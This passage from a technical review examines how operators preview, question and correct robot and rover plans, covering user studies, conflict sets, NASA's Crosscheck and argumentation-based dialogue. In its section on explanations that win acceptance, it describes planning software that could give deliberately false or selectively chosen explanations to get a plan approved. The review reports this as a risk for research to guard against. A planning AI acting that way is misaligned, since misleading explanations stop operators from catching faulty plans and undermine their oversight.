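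Schroder and colleagues tested SHRIMP with 35 people. Each participant did one assigned job (setting a table, preparing a snack or clearing a table) with three versions of the interface, in varying order. One version hid the plan, so participants could change it only by rewriting their request. Another showed the upper level of the list without letting them expand, step through or edit it. The full version had every feature. Participants had up to ten minutes to plan with each version.

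With the full version, participants rated their control over the robot at 3.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.15 when the plan was hidden (*p* = 0.007). They also rated the system more transparent, at 4.77 compared with 4.34 (*p* = 0.026). Seeing only the upper level produced no significant improvement on either measure. Participants revised their plans about seven times on average with the full version and fewer than four times with each of the others.

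Despite these benefits, participants reported a higher workload with the full version (37.9) than with the read-only list (29.9), although the difference was significant only for clearing the table, the easiest job. For that job, the extra controls seem to have been mostly a burden. Some participants who knew a plan was wrong also kept rewording their request to move an object, when editing its position would have been more efficient.

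Participants felt more in control, but the versions did not differ significantly in how many parts of the job succeeded. All three versions included the simulation, so the study cannot show how much the simulation helped. It also did not record how often people rejected a bad plan, which is what experiments on transparency need to measure.

### A virtual robot in the room

A motion plan is harder to show on a flat screen, because the operator has to work out depth from a picture. With a headset, the operator can walk around a life-size virtual robot as it follows the planned path. This preview requires a finished motion plan that specifies the position of every joint along the way.

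*Semi-Autonomous Planning and Visualization in Virtual Reality* (LeMasurier, Allspaw and Yanco, 2021) presents an interface of this kind for remote operators. In an earlier version, the robot's arm could copy the operator's arm movements immediately. The software sometimes chose strange joint positions or brought the arm needlessly close to an obstacle, and the operator had no chance to prevent it.

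In the new version, the operator places numbered models of the gripper where the real gripper should go, and sets how far it should open or close at each point. A model turns orange if it is farther from the robot than the arm can reach. This check is quick but crude, because the arm may be unable to reach a closer point at the required angle. If the motion planner then fails to find a path to a point, the model at that point turns red. If planning succeeds, a turquoise copy of the robot performs the whole movement while a second virtual robot shows where the real one is. The operator can confirm, alter or reject the plan.

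*ERUPT* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a headset program that also lets the operator change the surroundings. The operator drags a virtual robot to its starting and final positions, chooses a planning algorithm and asks for a path, which a virtual robot then follows. If the arm passes too close to a place where someone may stand, the operator can put a virtual block there and plan again. Pressing "Execute Trajectory" sends the path to the real robot.

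For this to work, the planner and the display must use the same positions for everything in the scene. ERUPT sends each change made in the headset to the planner's model of the scene, which takes about 40 milliseconds to update when a block is moved and about 1.7 seconds when a detailed shape with 20,000 triangles is added. The user cannot correct the path directly and can only influence it by changing the obstacles, the goal or the algorithm. Neither ERUPT's developers nor LeMasurier and colleagues had tested their interface in a user study when they described it.

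### Can people see a collision coming?

*Communicating and controlling robot arm motion intent through mixed-reality head-mounted displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2019) provides better evidence on headsets. A mixed-reality headset draws virtual objects over the wearer's view of the real room. The researchers asked 32 novices to judge whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person saw the same 14 movements with three interfaces, and half of the movements led to a collision. The blocks hid one another, so no single viewpoint was enough.

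| Interface | Correct judgements | Sensitivity (*d*′) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset showing the planned path over the real table | 76% | 1.79 | 11.95 s |
| Monitor showing the path in a 3D model of the scene | 66% | 0.94 | 19.39 s |
| No preview: watching the real arm, with a stop button | 60% | 0.79 | Not comparable |

Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well people tell the two kinds of movement apart, regardless of how readily they predict a collision. It is the rate of correct alarms minus the rate of false alarms, after both are converted to a standard scale. Someone who always predicts a collision scores zero, because the two rates are equal.

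The headset did significantly better than the monitor on all three measures. It cut the time by 38 per cent, although the earlier conference version, *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (Rosen, Whitney and colleagues, 2017), reported a 62 per cent reduction based on the same average times. The monitor's lead over watching the real arm was not significant, so a preview on a screen did not clearly make people better at recognising a collision, although it does let an operator refuse the movement before it starts.

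Some of the headset's advantage may have come from letting people see the real blocks, while those at the monitor saw a point cloud from one depth sensor. Even with the headset, participants misjudged about a quarter of the movements, although they knew exactly what fault to look for. In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, MIT relied on trained operators to spot collisions by eye, but the headset results are a reason to keep an automatic collision check as well when the operators are novices.

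The researchers first tried a looping animation as the preview, but found in early tests that people had to watch it several times to inspect the whole path. For the experiment they used a trail of still arms, coloured from light to dark blue to show the direction of movement. The trail lets the operator compare the whole path with the blocks at once.

### How a preview can mislead

A preview is accurate only if the simulated robot and scene match the real ones. In SHRIMP, the same control software drives the real and simulated arms, but the simulation runs about 200 control cycles a second and the real arms run 1,000, so the team had to tune the simulated controller to match the real arms' response. The camera was another source of error, and the researchers kept adjusting the window blinds during the study so that it could detect the objects. If the camera misplaces a cup, the preview can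 show the gripper grasping it even though the real gripper will miss.

ERUPT's planner and display share one model of the scene, so an obstacle that nobody has entered is missing from both, and the virtual arm will pass through the space it occupies. An operator in the room with a see-through headset may notice the real object, but a remote operator sees only what the sensors and stored models provide. ERUPT's planner also handles only stationary obstacles, so its previews can't show a person walking into the robot's path.

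Mixed-reality overlays have their own errors. Rosen and colleagues noticed that the virtual arm drifted by several centimetres during long use, enough to make a near miss look like a collision or the reverse. Their headset also drew virtual objects in front of real ones that should have hidden them, which made depth harder to judge.

Even when the model is roughly right, a smooth animation can make a guess look like a fact. Polaris cannot plan for a person whose location is unknown, so its map would show the resident in one definite place even if the caregiver was guessing. A display could show a range of possible positions or arrival times, but only if the planner calculated that range and the designers chose to show it. EUROPA's plans, for example, could represent many timetables, but MAPGEN displayed only one.

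Software can take over some of the checking. *RoboCritics* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2026) added programs called critics that examine a robot's simulated movements for safety and performance problems, report them to the user and offer automatic fixes. These critics could catch faults that people overlook in an animation, but they cannot detect obstacles missing from the simulation.

### What a preview cannot explain

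A perfect preview would let the rover's operator see that the panorama was wrong, but it would not show whether the drive had to come first. The animation would look the same whether a rule required that order or the planner chose it for convenience, but reversing the order would break the plan only in the first case.

The coloured rings used by Dias Cantareira and colleagues give part of the reason for an action by showing which goals it serves. But they don't explain why the drive comes before the panorama, since both would serve their goals in either order. To decide whether to insist on a different plan, the operator needs to know what would happen if the panorama came first, and a preview shows only the plan the planner chose.

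## Explaining why the planner chose or refused something

An operator who wonders what would happen if the panorama came before the drive can ask the planner for a second plan in that order and compare it with the original. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues studied what people ask about plans, then built a general method based on such comparisons (*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, 2021).

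### What people ask about a plan

The researchers showed three animated plans to 15 people who did not work in planning: a family crossing a river, trucks and aircraft delivering packages, and a robot arranging objects on a grid. The participants wrote down every question they had, and 157 of the 168 questions were "why" questions.

| Form of question | Number asked | What it would be for the rover |
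|---|---|---|
| Why do A, rather than not do it? | 75 | Why drive at all today? |
| Why do A at this point, rather than B? | 35 | Why drive at 11:00 rather than take the panorama? |
| Why not do A? | 17 | Why is there no second panorama? |
| Why do A before B, rather than after it? | 10 | Why does the drive come before the panorama? |
| Why do A at this time, rather than another? | 14 | Why can the drive not start at 12:15? |
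| Anything else | 17 | How does the planner work? |

Every question above the last row is contrastive. It asks "why A rather than B?", where B is what the person expected. People often leave B out, even though the answer depends on it. Krarup and colleagues illustrate this with the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but not why he robbed anything.

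By this count, 90 per cent of the questions were contrastive, but that includes every plain "why did the robot do that?", on the assumption that the person meant "rather than not do it". Only 35 questions named another action the person had expected at that point. An interface therefore has to help operators state their alternative, and the researchers' own tool requires them to do so.

The participants also knew the rules of each problem. People who are still learning a planning model ask different questions. Krarup and colleagues recall a project to automate drilling in which users first asked mainly about the model, then asked about particular actions once they trusted the model.

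### Answering with a second plan

The method turns the operator's alternative into a constraint, adds it to the planning model and runs the planner again. The interface then shows the old and new plans side by side and highlights the actions that differ. The operator can add another constraint to the new plan, go back to an earlier one, or stop.

Let Π be the planning model and φ the condition that the operator's question implies, such as "the drive starts at 12:15". The restricted model, Π × φ, is defined so that every plan for it is also a plan for Π and satisfies φ. If π is the original plan, π′ is the plan for the restricted model and *M* measures plan cost, then *M*(π′) − *M*(π) is the cost added by the operator's alternative.

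Their main example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, have to put two pallets on the right shelves. In the original plan, Jerry carries both pallets, one after the other, and the work takes 20.0 time units. A user might ask why Tom, who passes the second pallet early on, does not pick it up. A plan in which Tom has to pick it up takes 23.5 units. The new timetable shows that Jerry stands still for 11 units until Tom is out of the way, because two robots can't occupy the same place.

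The planner needs no changes. To force Tom to load the pallet, the software gives the loading action an extra effect, which records that the action has happened, and adds that record to the goals. Any planner that reads the same modelling language can solve the modified problem.

In tests on standard planning problems, the extra constraint usually added less than four seconds to planning. But the planner found no plan within the time limit for 86 of the 840 restricted problems. In those cases, the user learns only that the search failed, which does not prove the alternative impossible.

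A planner can also satisfy a constraint without doing anything useful. When the researchers required Tom to prepare a shelf that no pallet needed, in the new plan Tom prepared it and then continued as before. A user who wanted the shelf for some purpose would learn little from comparing the two plans.

In the tests on harder problems, many of the constraints led to better plans than the original, even though the researchers had generated the questions at random. In one case, a constraint shortened a plan of 256 time units by about 85 units. Planners often stop at a good plan because finding the best one would take too long. So the answer to "why A rather than B?" is sometimes that B is better and the planner had not found it. An operator who assumes that the first plan is optimal will give up good objections too easily.

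Krarup and colleagues then gave the tool to 20 volunteers. Ten saw the differences between the two plans highlighted, and ten saw the plans without highlighting. The first group asked 5.1 questions on average and the second 3.7. Responding to statements about whether the explanations were satisfying, the first group typically chose "somewhat agree" and the second "neutral". The study measured satisfaction, so it can't show whether anyone understood the plan correctly. Several participants also wanted to know the logic behind an action, which they would have to work out themselves from a comparison of two timetables.

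The method has since spread to more complicated models. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) presents a web tool that answers such questions for plans in which some quantities change continuously and others in discrete steps.

### Finding the cause of the difference

Software can explain why the second plan is worse by removing parts of the problem, which researchers call abstraction, until the two plans are equally good. Whatever it removed is a cause of the difference.

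Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, tested whether people explain plans this way. In one of their four problems, a driver has to deliver meat to a butcher and cereals to a grocer. Meat spoils after 21 minutes without refrigeration, so the driver of an unrefrigerated truck has to visit the butcher first, and that plan takes longer than the one for a refrigerated truck. Saying "it takes a longer route" describes the difference without explaining it. Both trucks could take the quicker route if the meat did not spoil, so the spoilage rule is the explanation.

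The researchers measure how well an abstraction explains a difference by how much of the difference it removes:

convergence = 1 − (cost difference after the abstraction ÷ cost difference before it)

A value of 1 means the abstraction accounts for the whole difference, and 0 means it is irrelevant. A second check is whether the abstraction changes the cost of the original plan, because removing all the goals, for example, would make any two plans equal but leave nothing to plan for.

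Twenty people wrote 160 explanations, of which 123 gave a cause and 37 only described what differed. The researchers matched 94 per cent of the explanations to at least one abstraction. This is limited support for the method, because almost any explanation that mentions a rule or a duration would count as a match. The finding that 60 per cent of the abstractions removed the whole difference is more informative.

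People also gave wrong causes. Of the 265 abstractions in their explanations, 48 were irrelevant. In a satellite problem, for example, participants blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing other things. Software that tests each candidate cause against the planning model would not make this mistake, so it is worth computing explanations even when the operator thinks the cause is obvious.

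### Conflict sets

When the planner refuses a request, there is no second plan to compare. The standard explanation for a refusal is a conflict set, a minimal group of constraints that no plan can satisfy together. "Minimal" means that dropping any one constraint would make the rest of the group satisfiable, so the operator could remove that conflict by changing any one of them.

A conflict set is only useful if a person can read it. MAPGEN could display conflict sets, and operators found them helpful while entering constraints. When operators were building a plan, though, a set could contain hundreds of constraints, and only the software's developers used them, for debugging.

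Bresina and colleagues trace this length to the way operators built plans. Each time an operator added an activity, the planner began to enforce that activity's constraints on a plan it had made without them. These constraints often contradicted ordering decisions the planner had already made, and the chain of reasons could extend through much of the plan. MAPGEN also broke each large activity into smaller ones. If the large activity's duration contributed to a conflict, the set included all the constraints between its parts.

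The team worked on two ways to shorten the conflict sets. The first replaces all those internal constraints with a single statement of the large activity's duration. The second merges chains of durations and scientists' requests into one item, since the operator should already know them. On examples from the mission, the two methods together typically made a set about ten times shorter.

That would still leave dozens of items in the worst cases. Bresina and colleagues suggested also summarising the long detours through ordering decisions and letting the operator expand any puzzling item. They nevertheless called the need for better explanations the clearest lesson of the mission, and thought the most important were explanations of why the planner could not do something.

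### Real constraints and ordering decisions

The three-job rover shows why the content of a conflict set matters as much as its length. In its current plan, the arm measurement starts at 10:00, the drive at 11:00 and the panorama at 12:30. Suppose the operator asks to start the drive at 12:15 and the planner refuses. The conflict set is short:

- The drive starts at 12:15.
- The drive takes 90 minutes.
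- The panorama comes after the drive.
- The panorama ends by 13:30.

The drive would finish at 13:45, after the panorama's deadline. The last three lines are all true of the current plan, so an operator could easily conclude that the rover cannot drive that late.

But no rule puts the panorama after the drive, so that line is an ordering decision. If the panorama moves to 11:00, the rover can drive from 12:15 to 13:45, before its working window closes at 14:00. The panorama would then also show the site the scientists wanted.

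| Requested start of the drive | If the planner keeps its order | If the planner may change the order |
|---|---|---|
| 11:30 | Possible | Possible |
| 12:15 | Refused | Possible |
| 12:45 | Refused | Refused: the drive would end at 14:15 |

An explanation therefore has to separate real constraints from ordering decisions. The refusal at 12:45 results from the length of the drive and the end of the window, so the operator can only accept it or ask someone to extend the window. The refusal at 12:15 results from an ordering decision, which the planner can undo.

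Marking the ordering decisions in the conflict set helps, but it does not show whether the request is possible, because some other rule might block every other order too. To find out, the planner has to drop its ordering decisions and search again. MAPGEN offered a manual version of this. When an operator dragged an activity normally, the planner kept the existing order and pushed other activities along. A "super-move" suspended the ordering decisions until the operator released the activity.

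The second-plan method of Krarup and colleagues avoids the problem for most questions because it solves the restricted planning problem from the beginning. For questions of the form "why A at this point, rather than B?", however, it keeps the plan up to that point, so the new plan will still contain any early ordering decision that caused the trouble.

### Crosscheck

Before Perseverance landed in 2021, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built Crosscheck, a tool for explaining a scheduler's results, including its refusals. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes both the tool and the scheduler.

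The scheduler places activities in the timetable in order of priority and never moves them afterwards. An activity can therefore be left out because a more important one already occupies the only suitable time, even if the more important one could easily have gone elsewhere. The team chose this simple procedure because the rover's processor is very slow. The same algorithm had to work on the ground and on Mars, so that staff could get used to it before the rover began to schedule for itself.

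Crosscheck first uses a binary search to find the point in the priority order at which the failed activity stops fitting. Suppose the failed activity is 32nd in the order. Crosscheck reruns the scheduler with roughly the first 16 activities and the failed one. If the failed activity now fits, the point is later in the order, and the next trial uses about 24 activities. If it still fails, the next trial uses about eight. Each trial halves the range, so about five runs are enough.

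Planners can use the result to narrow their search, because changing activities that the scheduler places after that point can't fix the failure. Dependencies between activities complicate the trials. If an activity needs the drill to be stowed, and two earlier activities could stow it, a trial with only one of them might fail only because the other is missing. Crosscheck therefore leaves such a requirement out until every activity that could satisfy it is in the trial.

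The tool then looks for the smallest set of constraints that together leave too little time for the activity. It works out when each kind of constraint, such as the allowed hours, the use of the arm or the need for another activity to finish first, would let the activity run. It checks every kind alone, then every pair, then every group of three, and stops at the first size where it finds such a set. For instance, a 30-minute measurement may have to take place between 10:00 and 11:30, while the arm is free only from 11:15. Either condition alone leaves enough time, but together they leave only 15 minutes.

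With *n* kinds of constraint there are up to 2ⁿ groups to check, but on realistic plans Crosscheck never needed a group larger than three. This is partly because, when every constraint allows one unbroken stretch of time, the time they share runs from the latest start to the earliest end, and at most two constraints set those limits. Groups of three or more arise only when a constraint allows several separate stretches.

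Crosscheck did not solve the problem that had defeated MAPGEN. It counts kinds of constraint, and each kind may combine several individual constraints. The scheduler has also fixed the times of all the earlier activities, so everything that led to "the arm is busy until 11:15" is reduced to that one fact. This makes the explanation readable, but the operator cannot tell from the conflict set alone whether the arm has to be busy then or the scheduler happened to put a flexible activity there.

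Other failures have no single cause. For example, the rover's battery may be too low because of everything it has done since morning. In these cases Crosscheck lists the activities before a chosen time in order of their energy use. In one example from Agrawal and colleagues, warming up the drive system and the arm used far more energy than keeping the computer on, so a planner would save more energy by moving a drive to a warmer hour than by shortening the time the computer is on.

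NASA's science planners, the future users of Crosscheck, tested it in weekly sessions during development. Agrawal and colleagues report that in most cases users could tell what to change from the short notes attached to each failed activity. This is encouraging because the users were working on the kind of plans they would later have to make. But the evidence comes from the tool's developers, who give no count of correct and incorrect diagnoses.

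Users without a scheduling background found some terms unfamiliar, and they needed to know that the scheduler works in order of priority. The list of energy users could also mislead. If the battery was full at noon, for example, the list for an afternoon shortage still included the morning's activities, which could not explain it. Crosscheck identified the conflicting constraints but did not propose specific changes to them. The developers left that for later work.

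### What the operator would have to give up

When people want more than a robot can do, they need to know which of their goals can't be achieved together. Showing them a second plan answers this only partly. If the second plan moves a drive later and drops a panorama, the operator can't tell whether every plan with a later drive would drop the panorama or only this one.

In *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested explanations that cover all possible plans. A plan property is something a user may want from a plan, such as "shopping comes before sports". Property *p* excludes property *q* if no plan has both. The software works out in advance every minimal conflict set, a group of properties that no plan can combine. If a user asks why the plan doesn't include shopping before sports, the answer might be that a child would then miss a music lesson. If there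 is no such conflict, the software answers that the property is possible.

The rover's operator needs this last answer. When the operator asks why the panorama does not come before the drive, the answer should be that it can, without losing anything else from the plan.

The researchers recruited paid participants online for three problems: a parent's busy afternoon, deliveries by truck, and a Mars rover with limited power and time. Each problem had 40 participants, half of whom could ask for explanations. Every property was worth points, and better plans earned participants a larger bonus.

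People who received explanations did clearly better on the problem about a parent's afternoon. On the delivery problem, they had a smaller lead after the first 12 minutes. They also had a smaller lead on the rover problem, but it disappeared after about 21 minutes. The rover problem was the hardest, and people who had used the software before benefited more from the explanations there.

These results probably overstate the benefit of the explanations somewhat. The researchers excluded 11 people from the group with explanations because they never asked a question, and replaced them with people who did. They did not filter the other group in a similar way, so the comparison may partly reflect greater diligence in the group with explanations. Participants who asked more questions also tended to find better plans, but this link was weak and not statistically significant.

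In their comments, participants without explanations most often asked for clarification of the rules, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to collect. Thirteen people asked for something of this kind, which conflict sets don't provide. Krarup and colleagues found almost no such questions in their study, probably because their participants had simpler problems and had already watched the plans in action. Operators who are new to a planning model may need to ask what the robot can do before they can question its choices.

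In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) report a pilot study in which people without training often struggled to think of questions, asked only a narrow range of them, and used the explanations less than the researchers had intended. The team therefore added a language model that suggests questions, translates the user's wording into a formal query, and puts the result into ordinary language. A separate algorithm computes the explanation. For example, a parent who has agreed to take the children to an evening match might ask how to find time to cook dinner. The algorithm finds that no plan includes both, and the language model turns this result into the answer that the parent would have to cancel the match.

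This division of labour keeps the language model from inventing conflicts in the computation, but the model can still misinterpret the question, and the user would then get a correct answer to something they did not ask. Fouilhé and colleagues note that a more advanced version could check its interpretation with the user. That check seems essential for plan review, because the operator sees only the final sentence.

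### Why the robot takes this path

Motion planners raise the same questions in a harder form. A planner that fails to find a path often returns nothing but a failure notice. Brandão, Canal and colleagues, in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, built prototypes that explain both failures and unexpected paths, and tried them on a simulated household robot in four situations:

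| Situation | Explanation |
|---|---|
| The robot reaches for a handle from the side, and the user expected it to approach from the front | The user's path causes a collision. A similar path without one exists, but it costs more than the planner's path. |
| The robot cannot grasp a water tap | It could reach a point 15 centimetres from the target if the planner dropped a limit on its speed. |
| The arm cannot move from above a table to below it | The search started from a poor first guess. With a different guess it succeeds. |
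| The robot goes around a table on one side, and the user expected the other | The planner had 10 seconds. With 30 seconds it would have found the user's path. |

For the tap, the software retries the problem with different combinations of constraints removed, then selects a result that keeps as many constraints as possible while staying close to the target. This resembles a conflict set, but it also shows the user how far the robot would fall short.

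The last two explanations concern the search rather than the robot or its surroundings. They are the motion planner's counterpart to ordering decisions, because no physical limit ruled out the path and the planner hadn't found it. An operator who mistook such a failure for a physical limit might move the table or abandon the task when another attempt would have been enough.

Twenty-nine people with motion planning experience gave each explanation a median rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4 for the failure explanations from their usual planners. The comparison is loose because participants rated four prepared examples against their general experience of other software. Three participants wanted to know why the other path took longer to find, for instance whether it ran through a narrow gap. Three others said the planner should try several initial guesses automatically, which would prevent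 some failures instead of explaining them.

The largest obstacle is the difficulty of asking the question. To ask "why this path rather than that one?", users had to set the robot's joint positions at several points along their own path. Brandão and colleagues consider this unsuitable for fast missions or for people without training. Their software helps a little by finding the nearest workable path when the user's path would hit something and asking whether the user meant that one, but the operator still has to draw up a path first.

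### Correcting the operator's model

Some plans look wrong because the operator is mistaken about the robot. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot that may fall over if it moves without first tucking in its arm and lowering its body. Its plan for carrying a block is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. An operator who doesn't know about the risk of falling would see tucking the arm as a waste of time.

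Here the person needs to know that the robot can move only with its arm tucked. Comparing the plan with a shorter one would not help, because no shorter plan exists in the planner's model. Model reconciliation searches for facts the person is missing. It compares the planner's model with an estimate of the person's model and looks for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that makes the plan look like the best one available.

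The explanation is complete if, in the person's model after the corrections, no plan costs less than the robot's. Every correction must agree with the planner's model.

A complete explanation can stop justifying the plan when the person learns more. Suppose the person now knows that the arm must be tucked, and then learns that the body must be lowered too. The plan looks wrong again because it has no separate step for lowering the body, and nobody mentioned that tucking the arm also lowers it. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further true correction can invalidate it. Such explanations are safer, but they need more facts and take longer to absorb.

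The form of the explanation also matters. *VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2021) reports a user study in which people, on average, understood corrections to their model better from a visual display than from text.

The method requires a model of what the operator believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the software has this model in the same format as its own, and that the person can work out the best plan from it. Both assumptions are unrealistic for a busy operator. Krarup and colleagues designed their second-plan method to work without knowledge of the user's model, and Brandão and colleagues doubt that software could find out which details of a robot's shape or limits a user has overlooked.

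A more serious difficulty is that the corrections only bring the person's model closer to the planner's. That is right for Fetch, but in the rover example the planner's model is the one that needs correcting, because it lacks the scientists' goal of photographing the first site. Reconciliation would treat that goal as the error and explain that the panorama need not show any particular site.

An alert operator could use that explanation to discover the missing requirement and have someone add it to the planning model. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this, since the person may respond by negotiating a change to the robot's model. But they judge an explanation by whether the plan looks better to the person afterwards, so an explanation would pass even if it led a scientist to give up the right goal and accept the wrong photograph.

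### Explanations that win acceptance

A planner can also give a deliberately misleading explanation. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) describes a search-and-rescue exercise in which a teammate asks about a winding route through a damaged building. The old map shows a direct path, but rubble blocks it and other shortcuts. A truthful explanation has to mention every blockage. If the software did not have to follow its own model, it could give a false explanation that was shorter and easier to follow.

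A rule against false statements would not stop designers from influencing users' verdicts. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey of the field, points out that there may be several equally short explanations, and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. A designer could sway users by always choosing the explanation they like best.

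Greater trust is not evidence that an explanation was good. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software agents that act on explicit beliefs and goals, found that contrastive explanations increased people's trust and their confidence that the system was correct. In some scenarios, however, people given no explanation were more confident than people given a full one. Because confidence depends so much on the form of the explanation, it is weak evidence that the plan is right. Finding out whether explanations improve operators' verdicts requires tests with faulty plans.

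A true statement could mislead the rover's operator. If the operator asks why the panorama comes after the drive, the software might respond that the panorama still ends half an hour before its deadline. The operator would probably take this as the reason for the order and approve the plan. A useful answer would be that no rule requires this order and that the panorama could start at 11:00, before the rover leaves the site.

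## Objecting to a plan and getting a better one

Once the rover's operator knows that no rule requires the drive to come before the panorama, the operator needs to get a plan that puts the panorama first. Pressing "reject" stops the bad plan but gives the planner no information about what was wrong with it, so the operator has to state the objection in a form the planner can process.

### A plan as an argument

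When people plan together, they object by giving reasons. *Arguing About Plans* (Ferguson and Allen, 1994) draws on more than thirteen hours of recorded talk between pairs of people scheduling trains, who could not see each other and communicated only by microphone. They named the goal, picked out a part to work on, mentioned important actions and facts, pointed out problems in each other's proposals and asked for clarification. Nobody described a plan simply by listing its actions. Both partners treated many of the plan's details as agreed without ever mentioning them.

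A plain list of actions has no place for most of these remarks. Ferguson and Allen therefore represent a plan as an argument that certain actions will achieve the goal, and an objection as a counter-argument. They define the parts as follows:

- An *argument step*, written Φ → *p*, says that the premises Φ are a reason to believe the conclusion *p*. It is weaker than a proof, because further facts can overturn it. An argument is a set of such steps that leads to the goal without going in a circle.
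- Two steps *conflict* if their conclusions cannot both be true.
- Suppose that a step Φ → *p* in one argument conflicts with a step Ψ → *q* in another. The first argument is at least as *specific* as the second if Φ entails Ψ, so that it takes account of everything the second does.
- An argument *defeats* another if the two conflict and it is at least as specific.

In their example, two people have to get medical supplies to a port and onto a ship that leaves sometime between 4:00 and 6:00. A train would arrive at 5:00. A truck would arrive at 3:00 but cost three times as much.

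| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Train plan | The supplies are at the port at 5:00, and someone tries to load them. | The supplies get on board. |
| Objection | The same, and the ship left at 4:00. | Loading fails. |
| Reply | The same as for the train plan, and the ship stays until 6:00. | The supplies get on board. |
| Truck plan | The supplies are at the port at 3:00, the ship is still there, and someone tries to load them. | The supplies get on board. |

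The objection defeats the train plan because it uses the plan's premises plus one more. The reply conflicts with the objection, but neither is more specific, so the dispute stays open. It should stay open, since nobody knows when the ship will leave. Using the truck avoids the dispute because the ship cannot leave before 4:00.

Even the truck leaves little margin. In Ferguson and Allen's formal rules, loading takes an hour, so it would finish at 4:00, when the ship might leave. The rules require the ship to be in port only when loading starts, so a dock manager could object further by adding a premise about the end of loading. A plan that has survived every objection so far may still be open to one that nobody has raised, and Ferguson and Allen say that its standing depends on how long people have searched for counter-arguments.

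Ferguson and Allen's representation can also hold plans that are incomplete or wrong. It gives each action a family of rules, from one that includes every precondition to one that includes none. The software needs this flexibility because it must be able to represent a faulty proposal in order to discuss it.

Defeat does not settle every kind of disagreement, however. The truck's price is a good reason to hesitate, but it is not a counter-argument in this sense, because an expensive truck still gets the supplies on board. Ferguson and Allen leave cost to a separate comparison, and point out that the two people may not measure a plan's worth in the same way. The rover's operator has a similar difficulty, because if the goal is only to take a panorama, a photograph of the wrong site achieves it. The operator's objection conflicts with the plan only if the goal names the site.

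### Finding the disputed premise

An argument scheme is a common pattern of reasoning that comes with a list of critical questions, each of which challenges one of its premises. Mahesar and Parsons (2021), in *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning*, wrote schemes for plans, with four questions that a user may ask:

| Critical question | What the planner has to show |
|---|---|
| Can this plan be a solution? | The actions lead from the initial state to one in which all the goals hold. |
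| Can the robot carry out this action? | The action's preconditions hold when it starts. |
| Can this state come about? | An earlier action produces it. |
| Can the plan achieve this goal? | The goal holds after one of the actions. |

The user can question the premises of each answer. In one example, block A is on block B, which is on block C, and the goal is to have C on A. The plan takes A off B, takes B off C and puts C on A. A user who doubts the last action learns that C is on the table and that nothing is on top of A or C. If the user asks how that state came about, the planner points to the removal of B. The user can keep questioning earlier steps until they reach the premise they doubt.

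The dialogue ends in one of three ways. If the planner cannot support a premise, the outcome is that the plan is invalid, and the unanswered question shows where it fails. If the user asks every permitted question and the planner answers them all, the outcome is that the plan is valid and the explanation acceptable. If the user stops asking before then, the outcome is "Explanation is acceptable". An operator who stopped because they were tired would therefore leave the same record as one who stopped because they were satisfied.

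Mahesar and Parsons prove that the argument for a plan survives all these questions exactly when the plan is valid. They assume a rational user who believes only the facts in the planning model. The rover's operator also knows which site the scientists want, but can't raise this through any of the four questions. The planner could therefore answer all of them correctly, and the dialogue would still end with the approval of a plan to photograph the wrong site.

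The dialogue therefore also needs a place for disagreements about preferences. In one approach to planning with several agents, they pool their knowledge first and then plan as if they were one. *Strategies for question selection in argumentative dialogues about plans* objects that this gives preferences no natural place in the discussion, and proposes using argument to criticise plans. In the shipping example, the two people might agree on every time and price and still disagree about the truck. They would then need to discuss how much a day's delay matters.

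### What a bare "no" leaves out

Clicking "reject" is much quicker than giving reasons, but a rejection without reasons rules out very little. Suppose the scientists want both the arm measurement and the panorama at the rover's first site, so the drive has to come last. The planning model allows all six orders of the three jobs, but only two put the drive last.

| Operator's response | Orders still possible | Orders among these that put the drive last |
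|---|---|---|
| "No" | 5 | 2 |
| "Panorama before drive" | 3 | 2 |
| "Drive last" | 2 | 2 |

If the planner chose at random among the remaining orders, a bare "no" would lead to another bad plan three times out of five. The results could be worse in practice, because a planner that runs the same search on the same inputs may return the same plan, and one that only avoids repeating the exact timetable could start every job a minute later and keep the order.

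A correction can also be incomplete. If an operator responds to the rover's original plan with the obvious correction, "panorama before drive", the rover can still take the panorama, drive away and do the arm measurement at the wrong site.

In *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing*, Parekh, Grothoff and colleagues (2025) found that simply rejecting a plan has limits when they designed a robot that cuts pork. The robot is an industrial arm with an electric carving knife. Software uses colour in a photograph of the meat to distinguish lean from fat, then plans a cut along the boundary. The interface draws this cut over the photograph for a worker to accept or reject.

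Shadows, reflections and variations in the meat's colour can all lead to a poor cut. But when a worker rejected a planned cut, the same software had to plan the next one by the same method. Even a worker who could see exactly where the knife should go had no way to show the software.

Parekh and colleagues therefore let workers redraw the cut. The plan is a series of points joined by straight lines, and the worker can drag, add or remove points. The robot then follows the corrected line. This suits meat cutting because the plan is a visible line on a familiar object, so the worker does not have to translate the correction into the planner's terms. An arm's motion plan would be much harder to redraw.

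The robot follows the worker's line as drawn, so the worker's mistakes can also end up in the cut. Neither the camera nor a worker looking at the photograph can see a bone inside the meat. A force sensor in the knife mount provides a separate check. In 20 trials with artificial bones, it detected contact every time, but the robot took about two seconds on average to stop.

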